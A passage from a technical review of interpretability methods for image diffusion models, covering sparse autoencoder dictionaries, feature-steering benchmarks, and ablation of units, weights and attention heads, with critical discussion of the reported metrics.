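Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, tell the SAE the denoising step $t$ by rescaling and shifting the activation $x$:

$$x_{mod} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t).$$

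A small network computes the scale and the shift. Its starting weights come from the part of the generator that adjusts activations to the step. Huang and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer.

Their standard dictionary has 73,728 features, 16 for each of the activation's 4,608 values. At each position, 5 percent of the features are active, or about 3,690. The code is sparse compared with the dictionary, but it has 80 percent as many non-zero numbers as the activation has values.

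On images outside the training set, the reconstructions have an average cosine similarity of 0.964 to the true activations, where 1 means the same direction. Even if every reconstruction has the right length, about 7 percent of the squared length is unexplained, since $1 - 0.964^2 \approx 0.07$. Cosine similarity can also overstate the quality of the reconstructions when activations have a lot in common. If the average activation made up 90 percent of the squared length, guessing it every time would give a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The mean squared error is 0.0102, about four times the error on the training data.

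Step information contributed little to these scores. Without it, the similarity was 0.962 and the error was 0.0126. Training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each picture had a larger effect, raising the similarity from 0.935 to 0.962 for an SAE without step information.

Huang and colleagues also generated pictures with the SAE inserted into the network. The FID against real pictures rose only from 7.30 to 7.45, compared with 7.93 for an SAE without step information. But FID does not detect when a picture changes into a different, equally realistic one. A score for whether objects have the colours specified in the prompt fell from 0.688 to 0.647, and to 0.589 when only 3 percent of the features were active. So some pictures probably changed in ways that matter to the user.

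The damage also depended on the layer. Inserting the SAE at block 4 raised the FID to 10.49 and cut a score for complex prompts from 0.412 to 0.141. At the last block, the FID was 7.34. An error at block 4 passes through 24 more blocks before the network makes its prediction, and each can enlarge it. Step information didn't always help either. At the second-to-last block, the SAE without it had an FID of 7.34, lower than the 7.64 of the SAE with it.

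Surkov and colleagues have evidence that a dictionary can work without step information. They trained theirs only on one-step generation, then applied it to SDXL Turbo's four-step process and the original Stable Diffusion XL's many-step process. Explained variance stayed high throughout, at least for the dictionary with 160 active features. The active features also stabilised quickly and then overlapped heavily from one step to the next.

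Reconstruction quality alone is therefore a weak argument for dictionaries that account for time. A better argument is that researchers want to know when a feature appears during image generation. In the preprint *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025), the sparse features change abruptly at the step where outlines form, even though part of the training loss penalises change between neighbouring steps.

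### Counting only what is new at each step

Yeung and colleagues design their dictionary mainly to capture timing. They take six steps from a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and join each position's activations at those steps into one list of 7,680 values. A single code with 50 active features describes the whole list, an average of about eight features per step.

Most of what a layer contains at one step it already contained at the step before. Yeung and colleagues therefore fit a linear prediction of each activation $a_i$ from the previous one and keep only the residual, the part that the prediction misses:

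$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Suppose a value normally falls by a tenth at each step, starting from 10, and a new object adds 5 at the third step. The values are 10, 9, 13.1 and 11.79, and the residuals after the first value are 0, 5 and 0. A dictionary of raw activations has to represent the object at both the third and fourth steps, while a dictionary of residuals represents it only at the third, because the prediction for the fourth step already includes it.

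Training the dictionary on residuals makes its features easier to place in time but makes it worse at reconstructing the raw activations. It explains 47 percent of their variance, while a dictionary of the same size and sparsity trained on raw sequences explains 58 percent. The residual dictionary is better at reconstructing the residuals, where it explains 31 percent of the variance and the raw dictionary explains 18 percent.

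The reconstruction scores higher if each step starts from the true activation at the previous step. The linear prediction from that activation alone explains 67 percent of the variance at the later steps, and adding the features raises this to 76 percent. Most of that score therefore comes from the prediction, which isn't counted in the short list of features.

Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps. They then trained a classifier to identify the step from the change in the features. It was right 45 percent of the time with the residual dictionary and 31 percent with the raw one, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Using a separate dictionary for each step raised accuracy to 63 percent, because the active features alone identify the step, but separate dictionaries can't track one feature across steps.

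They also compared their method with a TIDE-style SAE on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates pictures from class labels. The two rebuilt the activations about equally well, explaining 59 and 57 percent of the variance. The TIDE-style SAE had only 10 of its 13,248 features active per step, less than a tenth of a percent, whereas TIDE itself uses 5 percent. The same kind of SAE can thus use very few features or almost as many as there are numbers in the activation, depending on how much error the researchers allow.

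### Dead features in FLUX.1

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain much of the variance in a large transformer's activations even when almost all of the SAE's features are unused. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. In their first attempts, more than 99 percent of the features were dead and fewer than 1,000 were alive, yet the SAEs could explain over 60 percent of the variance.

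This seems to happen because a few dozen directions contain most of the variance in these activations. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1. An error of a tenth of the typical spread in the first direction adds as much squared error as ignoring the second. Training therefore assigns features to the few large directions, regardless of how much the small ones contribute to the picture.

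Shabalin and colleagues solved this by rotating the activations so that their coordinates no longer vary together, then scaling each coordinate to the same spread. Fewer than 30 percent of the features were then dead. The rescaling also changes the training error, which now weights every direction equally. Neither the original weighting nor the new one is based on the picture, so a small error doesn't guarantee that the SAE will preserve what a viewer would notice.

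The dictionary they examined most closely has 64,000 features, with 64 active at each position. They report that the share of variance left unexplained is typically 0.1 to 0.5, which is hard to compare with the figures from other studies. For their main comparison, they use a squared correlation between the true and rebuilt values, which ignores errors of scale. If every deviation from the mean is rebuilt at half its true size, the squared correlation is perfect, but the explained variance is only 75 percent by the formula that Yeung and colleagues use. The activations also come only from one-step generation, starting from pure noise, so the results don't show how many features later steps would need.

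Shabalin and colleagues also tried a dictionary made of saved activations, to which they added examples that the existing entries rebuilt badly. It generally reconstructed activations better than an SAE of similar size. But its entries mostly stood for general properties such as colours and textures, while the SAE had more features for objects such as hats and faces. The better reconstruction did not come with a more useful list. (Nor does a low error show that the features are the network's own, which takes a comparison with random baselines.)

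### From 32 features per position to 8,192 per image

All these dictionaries report their sparsity for one position at a time, and a picture has many positions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, give the total for a whole picture. Their aim is to remove unwanted concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they train BatchTopK SAEs on two of its cross-attention blocks, which bring the text prompt into the picture. Each dictionary has 1,280 features, with an average of 32 active at each position of a 16-by-16 grid. The number of active entries for one picture, at one layer and one denoising step, is therefore on average

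$$16 \times 16 \times 32 = 8{,}192.$$

Over a run of 50 steps, that would come to 409,600 entries for the same layer.

Each of the 8,192 entries is one feature at one position, so the same feature can be counted more than once. A picture can use at most 1,280 different features, because that is the size of the dictionary. If the 32 features at each position were picked at random, almost all 1,280 would appear somewhere in the picture, but neighbouring patches of sky are likely to share features. A picture made of ten uniform regions with no features in common would use 320.

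The number of distinct features matters more for explaining a picture, and it can be large even when the code is very sparse. A picture could use every feature in PEAK's dictionary with only 2.5 percent of the possible entries active. If merging positions shortened the list as much as it did in Mazur and colleagues' graphs, about 800 distinct features would remain, but this is only a guess because the model and dictionary are different.

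Most pictures have close to the average of 8,192 entries, but a fair number have far more or far fewer. Positions near the centre of the picture have more active features on average, and most positions near the edge have fewer. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of detail. A plain background needs only a few features, so most of its values are small and BatchTopK drops them, as it did for the sky in the earlier example. A face or a patterned dress has many large values, so BatchTopK keeps more.

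That explanation is plausible for the centre, where photographs usually show their subject, but it doesn't explain why the corners also have many active features. BatchTopK selects the largest values, which are not always the most informative, so positions with large activations could receive extra features whatever they depict. The unevenness also depends on the selection rule. After training, Jiang and colleagues switch to ordinary TopK, which allows at most 32 features at each position.

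The table compares the counts for five generators, each at one layer. The two SDXL Turbo rows are for Surkov and colleagues' first dictionary and their best one. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 row covers six denoising steps together, and each of the other rows covers one. The PixArt-α count assumes the model's full resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Generator | Features in dictionary | Active per position | Positions | Active entries per image |
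|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1,280 | 32 | 256 | 8,192 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3,840 | 50 | 64 | 3,200 |
| SDXL Turbo, first | 5,120 | 10 | 256 | 2,560 |
| SDXL Turbo, best | 5,120 | 160 | 256 | 40,960 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 64,000 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |
| PixArt-α | 73,728 | about 3,690 | 4,096 | about 15 million |

In these studies, "few" means that the features used at each position are a small share of the dictionary, from 0.1 percent for FLUX.1 to 5 percent for PixArt-α. The list for a whole image is still long. Even the shortest in the table has 2,560 entries, and rebuilding the layer from it visibly alters the picture. A list short enough for a person to read would have to leave out most of the active features, and activation values alone don't show which ones can be dropped without harming the picture.

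## What happens to the image when a few features are changed

To find out which of a picture's thousands of active features matter, researchers change a few of them and generate the picture again. They keep the prompt and starting noise the same, so any difference between the two pictures comes from the change to the features.

Researchers need two measurements to evaluate an edit, one for the change they wanted and one for everything else that changed. An edit that turns a dress red but also replaces the room behind it does well on the first and badly on the second. A stronger edit usually increases both kinds of change, so two methods are comparable only when they produce the same amount of intended change or the same amount of unintended change.

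### Moving features from one picture to another

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark for such edits. Each test has two prompts that differ in one respect, for example a big-eyed bunny and a big-eyed pig. The model generates both pictures from the same noise, and a segmentation model marks where the animals are. The researchers then generate the bunny again while adding some of the pig's features and subtracting some of the bunny's.

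They choose the features by comparing shares of activation. If $p_j$ and $b_j$ are the average values of feature $j$ inside the pig and inside the bunny, its score is

$$\gamma_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_i p_i} - \frac{b_j}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

A feature with 6 percent of the activation in the pig and 1 percent in the bunny scores 0.05, the difference between the two shares. The method adds the highest-scoring features and removes the lowest-scoring ones.

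The candidate features come from four of the 11 U-Net blocks that bring in the prompt. Surkov and colleagues picked these four by removing each block's update in turn and judging by eye how much the picture changed. Each block has 5,120 features, for a total of 20,480 candidates. The number transferred varies, and one setting transfers 160, or 0.8 percent of the candidates. The experiment uses the dictionaries with 160 active features per position.

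The picture's similarity to the pig prompt according to CLIP, a network that scores how well pictures match texts, measures the intended change. The LPIPS distance from the original bunny measures the unwanted change, but it also includes some of the intended change, because a bunny can't become a pig without moving away from the original.

RIEBench has 296 hand-checked prompt pairs in nine categories of edit. Surkov and colleagues compared editing with SAE features to editing with the 51,200 neurons in each block, and to a dense swap, which replaces a block's whole update for the original prompt with its update for the edit prompt. They report the results as curves, without a single score per method. In eight of the nine categories, images edited with SAE features came closer to the edit prompt for a given LPIPS distance.

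The dense swap was also highly effective, and the SAE edits approached its effectiveness as they moved more features. This is expected, because the features add up to the whole update, apart from the reconstruction error. The advantage of features is that a researcher can move some and leave the rest.

Deleting an object was the only one of the nine categories in which the chosen features did not beat the baselines. It is also the category that comes closest to testing whether the picture needed those features. In one example, the prompt describes a lion in a suit at a table with a laptop, and the edit subtracts the laptop's strongest features and adds features from the background. The deleted object often reappears elsewhere in the picture. The prompt still includes the object, and the edit affects only the area where it was, so the network can draw it in another place.

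Surkov and colleagues also counted how many of the selected features came from each block. Most came from up.0.1 for edits to colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for the other categories. Few came from down.2.1, which surprised them because its features had strong effects when they edited pictures by hand. But the ranking selects features that differ between the two pictures, and pictures with the same noise and nearly the same prompt probably have similar compositions. A block that controls composition would therefore have few features to swap, even if it strongly affects the image.

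Some blocks also have more local effects than others. When Surkov and colleagues added five times a feature's own activation in up.0.1, pixels in its active area changed by an average of 68.6 out of a possible 765, and pixels elsewhere by 21.9. For down.2.1, the figures were 101.4 and 78.7. (The table's caption swaps inside and outside, but according to the text the effect is stronger inside.) Changing one down.2.1 feature therefore alters much of the picture, even where the feature was not active.

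Yeung and colleagues used 290 of these prompt pairs to compare several dictionary designs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At equal image distortion, most differences in steering were within the margin of error. A dictionary's success at steering is therefore weak evidence that it divides the activation better than another dictionary does.

### From one denoising step to many

Although the dictionaries come from one-step generation, Surkov and colleagues ran RIEBench on SDXL Turbo's four-step process. They also show example edits on the original Stable Diffusion XL with 25 steps.

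The original model needs a different procedure because it uses *classifier-free guidance*. At each step, the network runs once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference between the two predictions. A feature added to both runs therefore largely cancels out. A tiger-texture feature had no visible effect when added to both, even at twice the strength that worked when it was added only to the run with the prompt. Adding the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracting it from the run without worked best.

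Edits applied at all 25 steps changed the picture a lot, while edits that began later preserved more of the original. Features in up.0.1 started to have an effect at later steps than those in down.2.1.

For FLUX.1 Schnell, Surkov and colleagues trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on one layer, with 20 active at each position. To edit an image, they add the chosen feature to the output of that layer and every layer after it. This worked in their examples, both with four steps on Schnell and with 25 steps on the related model FLUX.1-dev. The same direction can therefore be useful in a model the dictionary wasn't trained on, but adding it at every later layer is a much larger intervention than switching on one feature in one place.

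### What a feature can change depends on the step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied this timing in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate SAEs on activations from the start, middle and end of denoising, and labelled each feature with the objects that tend to appear where it is active.

With these labels, they could roughly predict the layout of the final picture from the first step, when the model's own preview still showed nothing recognisable. They measured accuracy by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and actual object regions divided by the area they cover together. It was about 0.26 for the first step in the U-Net's middle block and had largely levelled off by the middle of denoising.

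Predicting the layout from the features doesn't show that the features cause it, so Tinaz and colleagues also changed the features directly. They tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and suppressing them elsewhere. They also changed features related to three styles (cartoons, beach scenes and paintings). The table summarises the results.

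| Stage of denoising | Moving an object | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object moves to the chosen quarter | The composition changes, but the style does not appear |
| Middle | The layout stays and distortions appear | The style appears and the layout stays |
| Late | Only small details change | Only minor textures change |

In one attempt to move a book to the top left during the middle stage, a teacup there turned into a book and the large book stayed where it was. At that stage, changing the feature could still turn one object into another but could no longer move the main objects.

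The evidence is limited to example pictures for three objects and three styles. The style comparison has another weakness. Each stage has its own dictionary, so Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features at the middle stage and then looked for the features with the most similar labels at the other stages. If an early feature fails to produce a cartoon, the reason might be that the stage is too early to control style, or that the feature is a poor match for the middle-stage one.

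Controlling layout early in generation also required a large intervention. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that some information bypasses the edited block through the U-Net's skip connections and through the run without the prompt. To suppress features outside the chosen quarter, their printed formula subtracts one unit of each feature's direction, whatever its value there, rather than setting the feature to zero. If the features don't overlap, a feature at 0.2 ends up at −0.8 and one at 5 ends up at 4.

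### Changing the text instead

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, leave the image network alone and change the features of the text encoder, which turns the prompt into the numbers that guide generation. If $x$ is the encoding of the user's prompt and $x_C$ the encoding of a short text that describes a concept, they use

$$x' = x + W_{dec}\left(\lambda\,\text{enc}(x_C)\right).$$

Here enc is the SAE's encoder and $W_{dec}$ contains its feature directions. A negative $\lambda$ pushes the prompt away from the concept. The SAE used to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 3,072 features, with at most 32 active for each text token.

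On a standard set of prompts, the rate of nudity fell from 17.8 to 0.36 percent. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on these same prompts, so this result is less independent than those that follow. On four sets of prompts written to get around safety measures, the average rate fell from 87.05 to 4.28 percent. That was the best average among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, though MACE, which retrains the model, reached 1.68 percent. The unintended changes on ordinary prompts were moderate, with the FID rising from 16.71 to 18.67 and the CLIP score for matching the prompt falling from 31.3 to 30.8.

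A few text features can therefore control whether a concept appears in the image. But changing them is more like editing the prompt than finding the components that generate the image. The method also subtracts the same features from every prompt, including prompts that never contained them, such as one for an empty beach.

### One direction out of 18,432

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of whether changing one feature is enough for an edit. It trained 150 SAEs, each with 18,432 features, on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step. The SAEs cover five layers, three ways of enforcing sparsity, and five ways of preparing the activations or setting the starting offsets.

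The method finds a feature from a text query such as "red dress". For each feature, it collects the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture. SigLIP 2, a network that represents pictures and text in the same vector space, turns each patch into a vector, and the weighted average of these vectors represents the feature. *Direct* retrieval picks the feature whose average is closest to the query's vector. This can return a feature for dresses instead of one for red, so *contrastive* retrieval first subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress".

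The edit adds the feature's direction $u$, scaled to length 1, at every position $p$ inside the object:

$$h'_p = h_p + \rho R\,u.$$

$R$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and step, so $\rho = 0.3$ adds a vector 30 percent as long as a typical activation. Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths, from 0.05 to 1.5.

The benchmark has 1,000 editing cases, covering 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. The concepts are colours, materials, textures or patterns, local appearance, and states or shapes. In half the contexts, the original prompt doesn't specify the attribute; in the other half, it specifies a different one, such as a green dress when the target is red. The gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the object's region and the query, and the side effect is the LPIPS distance outside that region. Measuring them in different regions separates the two more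 cleanly than RIEBench does.

Xu and colleagues compare the retrieval method with a dense direction, which uses information that the retrieval method doesn't have. To compute it, they generate a second picture from the target prompt and take the difference between the two pictures' average activations in the object's region. The table gives the average gains, multiplied by 1,000. The SANA teacher is a slower model with more denoising steps, tested with SANA-Sprint's dictionaries. Each average over dictionaries covers 15 SAEs from the middle layer.

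| Generator | Dense direction | Direct, average | Contrastive, average | Contrastive, best dictionary | Best as share of dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 21.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 86% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 78% |
| SANA teacher | 34.8 | 19.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 86% |

A single retrieved feature reached up to 86 percent of the dense direction's gain. Contrastive retrieval had a higher average gain than direct retrieval for every dictionary on all three generators. Colours and textures were easier to change than states and shapes, such as whether an umbrella is closed or open.

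To get these gains, Xu and colleagues try all ten strengths for every edit and random seed and keep the one with the highest gain. Someone using one fixed strength should expect smaller gains.

Picking the best of ten strengths also inflates the score by chance. If the ten strengths changed the score at random, independently and with an average of zero, the best would be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The real scores are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but it still raises the result of every method tested at ten strengths. This may be why the dense direction scores higher than the target prompt itself on SANA-Sprint, 38.8 to 37.9, since the prompt is tested only once. SigLIP 2 is also used to choose the feature, choose the strength and score the result, so any quirk in its scoring affects all three steps.

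The 86 percent is hard to interpret because the steering benchmark has no random direction for comparison. Some of the gain may come from disturbing the region in any way and keeping the best result. If a random direction gained 15 points under the same procedure, the best feature on SANA-Sprint would exceed it by 18.4 points and the dense direction would exceed it by 23.8, so the share would fall from 86 to 77 percent.

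The edits also had sizable side effects. On SANA-Sprint, the LPIPS distance outside the object was 0.166 for the best feature and 0.147 for the dense direction. In one red-dress example, raising $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the object but did not make the dress match the query any better.

### Good reconstruction with few features in use

Xu and colleagues also counted the features in each dictionary that were active at least once in the last 256,000 training positions before the saved version. In an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt, one TopK dictionary explained 99.97 percent of the variance while using 1.5 percent of its features, or about 276. Only one of 184 randomly sampled features was active in enough pictures for the retrieval method to consider it.

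That dictionary is less sparse than its size suggests. The 64 features active at each position are only about a third of a percent of its 18,432 features, but nearly a quarter of the 276 in use. Shabalin and colleagues also found good reconstruction together with dead features in FLUX.1. In a late layer of SANA-Sprint, by contrast, a TopK dictionary had no dead features but explained only 85 percent of the variance.

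In every comparison, starting the SAE's offset at the average activation increased the number of features in use. It also improved steering in most cases for the two types of dictionary with the fewest usable features. But more features did not always help. On Nitro-1-PixArt, a dictionary with 1,583 searchable features had a gain of 22.6, while one with 18,189 had a gain of 18.5. The number of features available for editing is therefore no better than reconstruction as a guide to how many influence the picture.

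### Suppressing a style with one feature

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to remove one of ten artistic styles by changing a single feature, and checked the result with a style classifier. With the dictionaries they selected, the style disappeared in 53.8 percent of SANA-Sprint pictures and 44.0 percent of Nitro-1-PixArt pictures. For comparison, when they used the feature for a different style, it disappeared in 3.5 and 1.2 percent, respectively.

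The averages combine very different results for individual styles. On SANA-Sprint, the edit removed the mosaic style every time but the neon-lines style in only 2.5 percent of cases. On Nitro-1-PixArt, it removed mosaic in 32.5 percent of cases and neon-lines in 90 percent. Xu and colleagues also chose the two dictionaries using the same results they report, which probably inflates the averages somewhat.

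The comparison is useful but not very demanding. The 3.5 and 1.2 percent are close to the rates at which the classifier misses the style in unedited pictures, so changing the wrong feature had no net effect. The edit only acts where a feature is above a threshold, and a watercolour feature may never reach that threshold in a mosaic. A harder test would change an unrelated feature that is as active in the picture as the feature for its own style.

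Edits with another dictionary, for SANA-Sprint, removed the target style from 89.0 percent of pictures, but a control that changed the wrong feature also removed it from 49.5 percent. Much of the apparent success therefore came from damage that had little to do with the chosen style.

### A feature that can change a picture may not have shaped it

Most of these edits push features well beyond their unedited values, so they show what a feature can do but not what it contributed to the original image.

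Adding a feature can make an object appear even when removing that feature from another picture leaves the same object in place. Suppose a hat appears whenever features A and B add up to more than 3, and in a particular picture A is 0.3 and B is 4. Adding 5 units of A to a picture without a hat produces one, so A looks like a hat feature. But setting A to zero in the first picture doesn't remove the hat, because B's value of 4 is enough to produce it.

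Even an experiment described as turning a feature off can give the wrong answer. Removing a feature means subtracting its contribution once. Subtracting it six times leaves the feature at roughly minus five times its original value. Doing this to A lowers the total from 4.3 to 2.5, and the hat disappears. Surkov and colleagues use the same strength when they turn off the most active features in a picture of a sloth at a barbecue. The string lights and tents that vanished may have depended on those features, or they may have vanished because the network received a strong signal against them.

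Surkov and colleagues also tested single features by activating one with an empty prompt and everything else in the block switched off. For down.2.1, the resulting pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the feature's description, compared with 0.12 for random pictures and 0.25 for pictures generated from the description. A single feature can thus produce something like its label, but they made up for the missing features by multiplying its average active value by the number of features normally active, which was ten in their first dictionary.

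The D-Scope strengths are hard to compare with features' natural values because they are relative to the whole activation. If 64 active features were perpendicular, equally strong and together made up the activation, each would have an eighth of the activation's length ($\rho = 0.125$). Eight of the ten strengths are above that. Real features vary a lot in strength, so it would be more useful to compare each edit with the selected feature's own typical value.

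The style experiment multiplies a feature's activation by the negative of its average value on pictures of the style being tested. An activation of 3 becomes −6 if the average is 2, but only −0.3 if the average is 0.1, which is close to an ordinary ablation. The results may therefore combine cases where a feature was nearly removed with cases where it was strongly reversed.

RIEBench at strength 1 is closer to natural conditions because the features it adds have values from a real picture. But it also removes features in the same edit. When a bunny turns into a pig, the added pig features may have caused the whole change, and the picture may not have depended on the bunny features that were removed. Choosing features by following an attribution graph raises the same problem with the strength of the edit.

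Baker's method in *ESSI* (2026) distinguishes removal from reversal. Baker finds the features for a concept in SDXL Turbo by using a simple classifier to distinguish the object's region from the rest of the picture. Baker keeps the smallest set of features, up to 64, that gives the classifier 95 percent of the accuracy it has with the whole dictionary. The same set then has to work both for removing the concept and for adding it to other pictures.

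To remove a concept, Baker multiplies each selected feature's value $z_i$ by $\gamma\mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average value on pictures of the concept. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the features, and a negative value reverses them. Baker searches values of $\gamma$ from 0 down to −50 for the weakest edit after which a second classifier detects the concept in at most 5 percent of the positions where it did before. This classifier reads the full activation, so it can find traces of the concept in features that were not selected.

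If the search stops at 0, removing the features was enough to hide the concept from the classifier at that layer. If it stops at −30, the activation still contained the concept after the features were removed, and the edit had to offset what remained. Hiding the concept from the classifier at one layer doesn't guarantee that the object will disappear from the picture. Baker points out that later blocks and the text prompt can restore it.

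## Switching off attention heads, units and weights

Researchers can switch off a network's own units, attention heads and weights without first training a dictionary, so these experiments add no reconstruction error.

Such experiments can support the claim that a few components determine whether a particular thing, such as a curtain, appears in the picture, or the very different claim that a few components determine the whole picture. Checking the output with a curtain detector can test only the first claim.

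### Twenty units in a GAN

Unit ablation in image generators goes back to *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). The study used GANs that each generate one kind of scene, and mostly examined a layer with 512 channels, which it calls units. To find the units behind an object $c$, Bau and colleagues compared pictures with a set of units forced on to pictures with the same units at zero:

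$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{on})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{off})].$$

Here $s_c$ is the share of the picture that a segmentation network labels as the object. An optimiser assigns each unit a degree of intervention between 0 and 1 to make $\delta$ large, with a penalty that favours small sets of units. The method then uses the same 20 highest-ranked units for every picture from that generator.

Switching off 20 units, a different set for each object, removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what makes the scene a conference room or a bedroom. But chairs may also remain because other units can produce them, and ablating one set of 20 can't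 show which explanation is right.

They also hand-picked 20 units that seemed to cause visible flaws. Switching these off lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units gave 43.17. Removing the random units therefore did little harm to realism, although FID would not show changes to individual rooms.

### Scoring every weight at once

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, went down to the smallest parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4, its individual weights. Let $J(c, w)$ measure how strongly a model with weights $w$ generates a concept $c$. A *linear counterfactual estimator* predicts this measure after someone switches off any set of weights:

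$$J(c, \tilde w) \approx b_c + \sum_i \alpha_{c,i}\, m_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if weight $i$ stays and 0 if it is off, so $\alpha_{c,i}$ is the weight's contribution to the concept.

The direct way to find the contributions is to switch off many random sets of weights, record $J$ each time and fit the equation by linear regression. Earlier work on image classifiers needed 100,000 such trials to explain a single prediction. Nguyen and colleagues rejected this as too expensive for diffusion models, which take many steps to produce each picture. They used an approximation instead:

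$$\alpha_{c,i} \approx w_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

The derivative is the rate at which $J$ changes with the weight, and multiplying it by the weight's value estimates how much $J$ would fall if the weight were set to zero. Scoring all the weights takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Nguyen and colleagues used random removal only as a check. They switched off 1,000 random sets of weights, each a small portion of the model, and found that the predicted changes in $J$ correlated well with the actual ones. This is weaker support for removing the highest-scoring weights together, because those may depend on one another. If $J = w_1 w_2$, with weights of 2 and 3, each weight scores 6, so the predicted total loss is 12, but removing both lowers $J$ by only 6.

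To erase a concept, they defined $J$ as the squared difference between the noise the model predicts when prompted with the concept's name and the noise it predicts with an empty prompt. For each of ten object classes in turn, they set the top 0.1 percent of the weights to zero, then had a classifier label 500 pictures per class. The table shows the average accuracy when weights are removed from different parts of the U-Net.

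| Weights removed from | Erased class | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

The main results come from the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Setting a very small share of their weights to zero nearly eliminated the chosen class and lowered accuracy on the other classes by 7 points on average, and by almost 14 points when the chosen class was garbage trucks. In the rest of the network, the same method did far more damage to other classes, and in cross-attention and the residual connections it was also worse at erasing the chosen one. A concept can therefore be fairly local in one kind of layer and thoroughly mixed with others elsewhere. The 1,000 random trials measured only $J$, so they don't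 show how much accuracy the model loses when the same number of random weights are set to zero.

In a layer with ten million weights, switching off a tenth of a percent would also mean switching off up to 10,000 weights, which is too many for anyone to read through as an explanation.

Weights with negative scores suppress a concept, so removing them should strengthen it. For this experiment, Nguyen and colleagues defined $J$ by how well the model predicts the noise in five real photographs of the object. Removing the most negative weights raised the accuracy for cassette players from 7.2 to 27.6 percent and for chain saws from 69.0 to 98.2 percent. Accuracy for the other classes fell by 0.4 to 4 points. In a similar test on nudity, removing 0.1 percent of the weights raised a detector's count from 798 to 991 over 4,702 prompts.

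Another test shows the limits of a linear model. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the negative weights and left the positive ones unchanged. Multiplying by 1.5 left the average accuracy for the target class at 78.3 percent, but doubling cut it to 3.5 percent. In a linear model, multiplying by 1.5 would have half the effect of doubling. Some of the sharp drop may come from the classifier, whose label can switch suddenly while the image changes gradually.

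Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a concept is localised in a small number of weights, but attacks on the edited models suggest that removing those weights only blocks the usual route from the word to the object. Two methods that use the model's weights to search for prompts got the edited models to draw churches again in 40 and 48 percent of attempts, and parachutes in 46 and 56 percent. The models therefore still held the information needed to draw these objects. Several other erasure methods resisted the attacks less well, which Nguyen and colleagues count in favour of their hypothesis.

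### Heads that respond to a word

A head can be switched off more or less completely. At position $i$, a head computes

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a value from position $j$ and the attention weights $A_{ij}$ add up to 1. Removing the head means deleting the whole output $o_i$. A milder intervention sets $A_{ij}$ to zero for a single word $j$ and leaves the rest of the head running.

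Sometimes one head makes a large difference. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), cutting one head's attention to the words for a spatial relation lowered the share of pictures with the correct relation from 67 to 33 percent. Cutting another head's attention to the object words lowered shape accuracy from 90 to 76 percent. Since most shapes were still correct, the network must have another way to get information about shape. Other heads had little effect.

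Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, ranked the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by their relevance to each of 34 concepts. A head earned a point for a concept each time it attended to that concept's word more than to the words for the other 33. They then weakened the heads in order of relevance. In one example, an object lost its copper look after they had weakened the 11 most relevant heads. When they started with the least relevant heads instead, the copper stayed visible until they had weakened 71.

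"Weakening" here means multiplying a head's attention to the prompt's words by −2, which reverses the head's contribution and doubles it. Eleven heads were enough with this multiplier, but simply removing heads might take more. In the later *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the 30 heads most relevant to animals located the animal in a picture slightly better than all 128 did. That experiment didn't switch any heads off, so it shows where they attend but not what they contribute.

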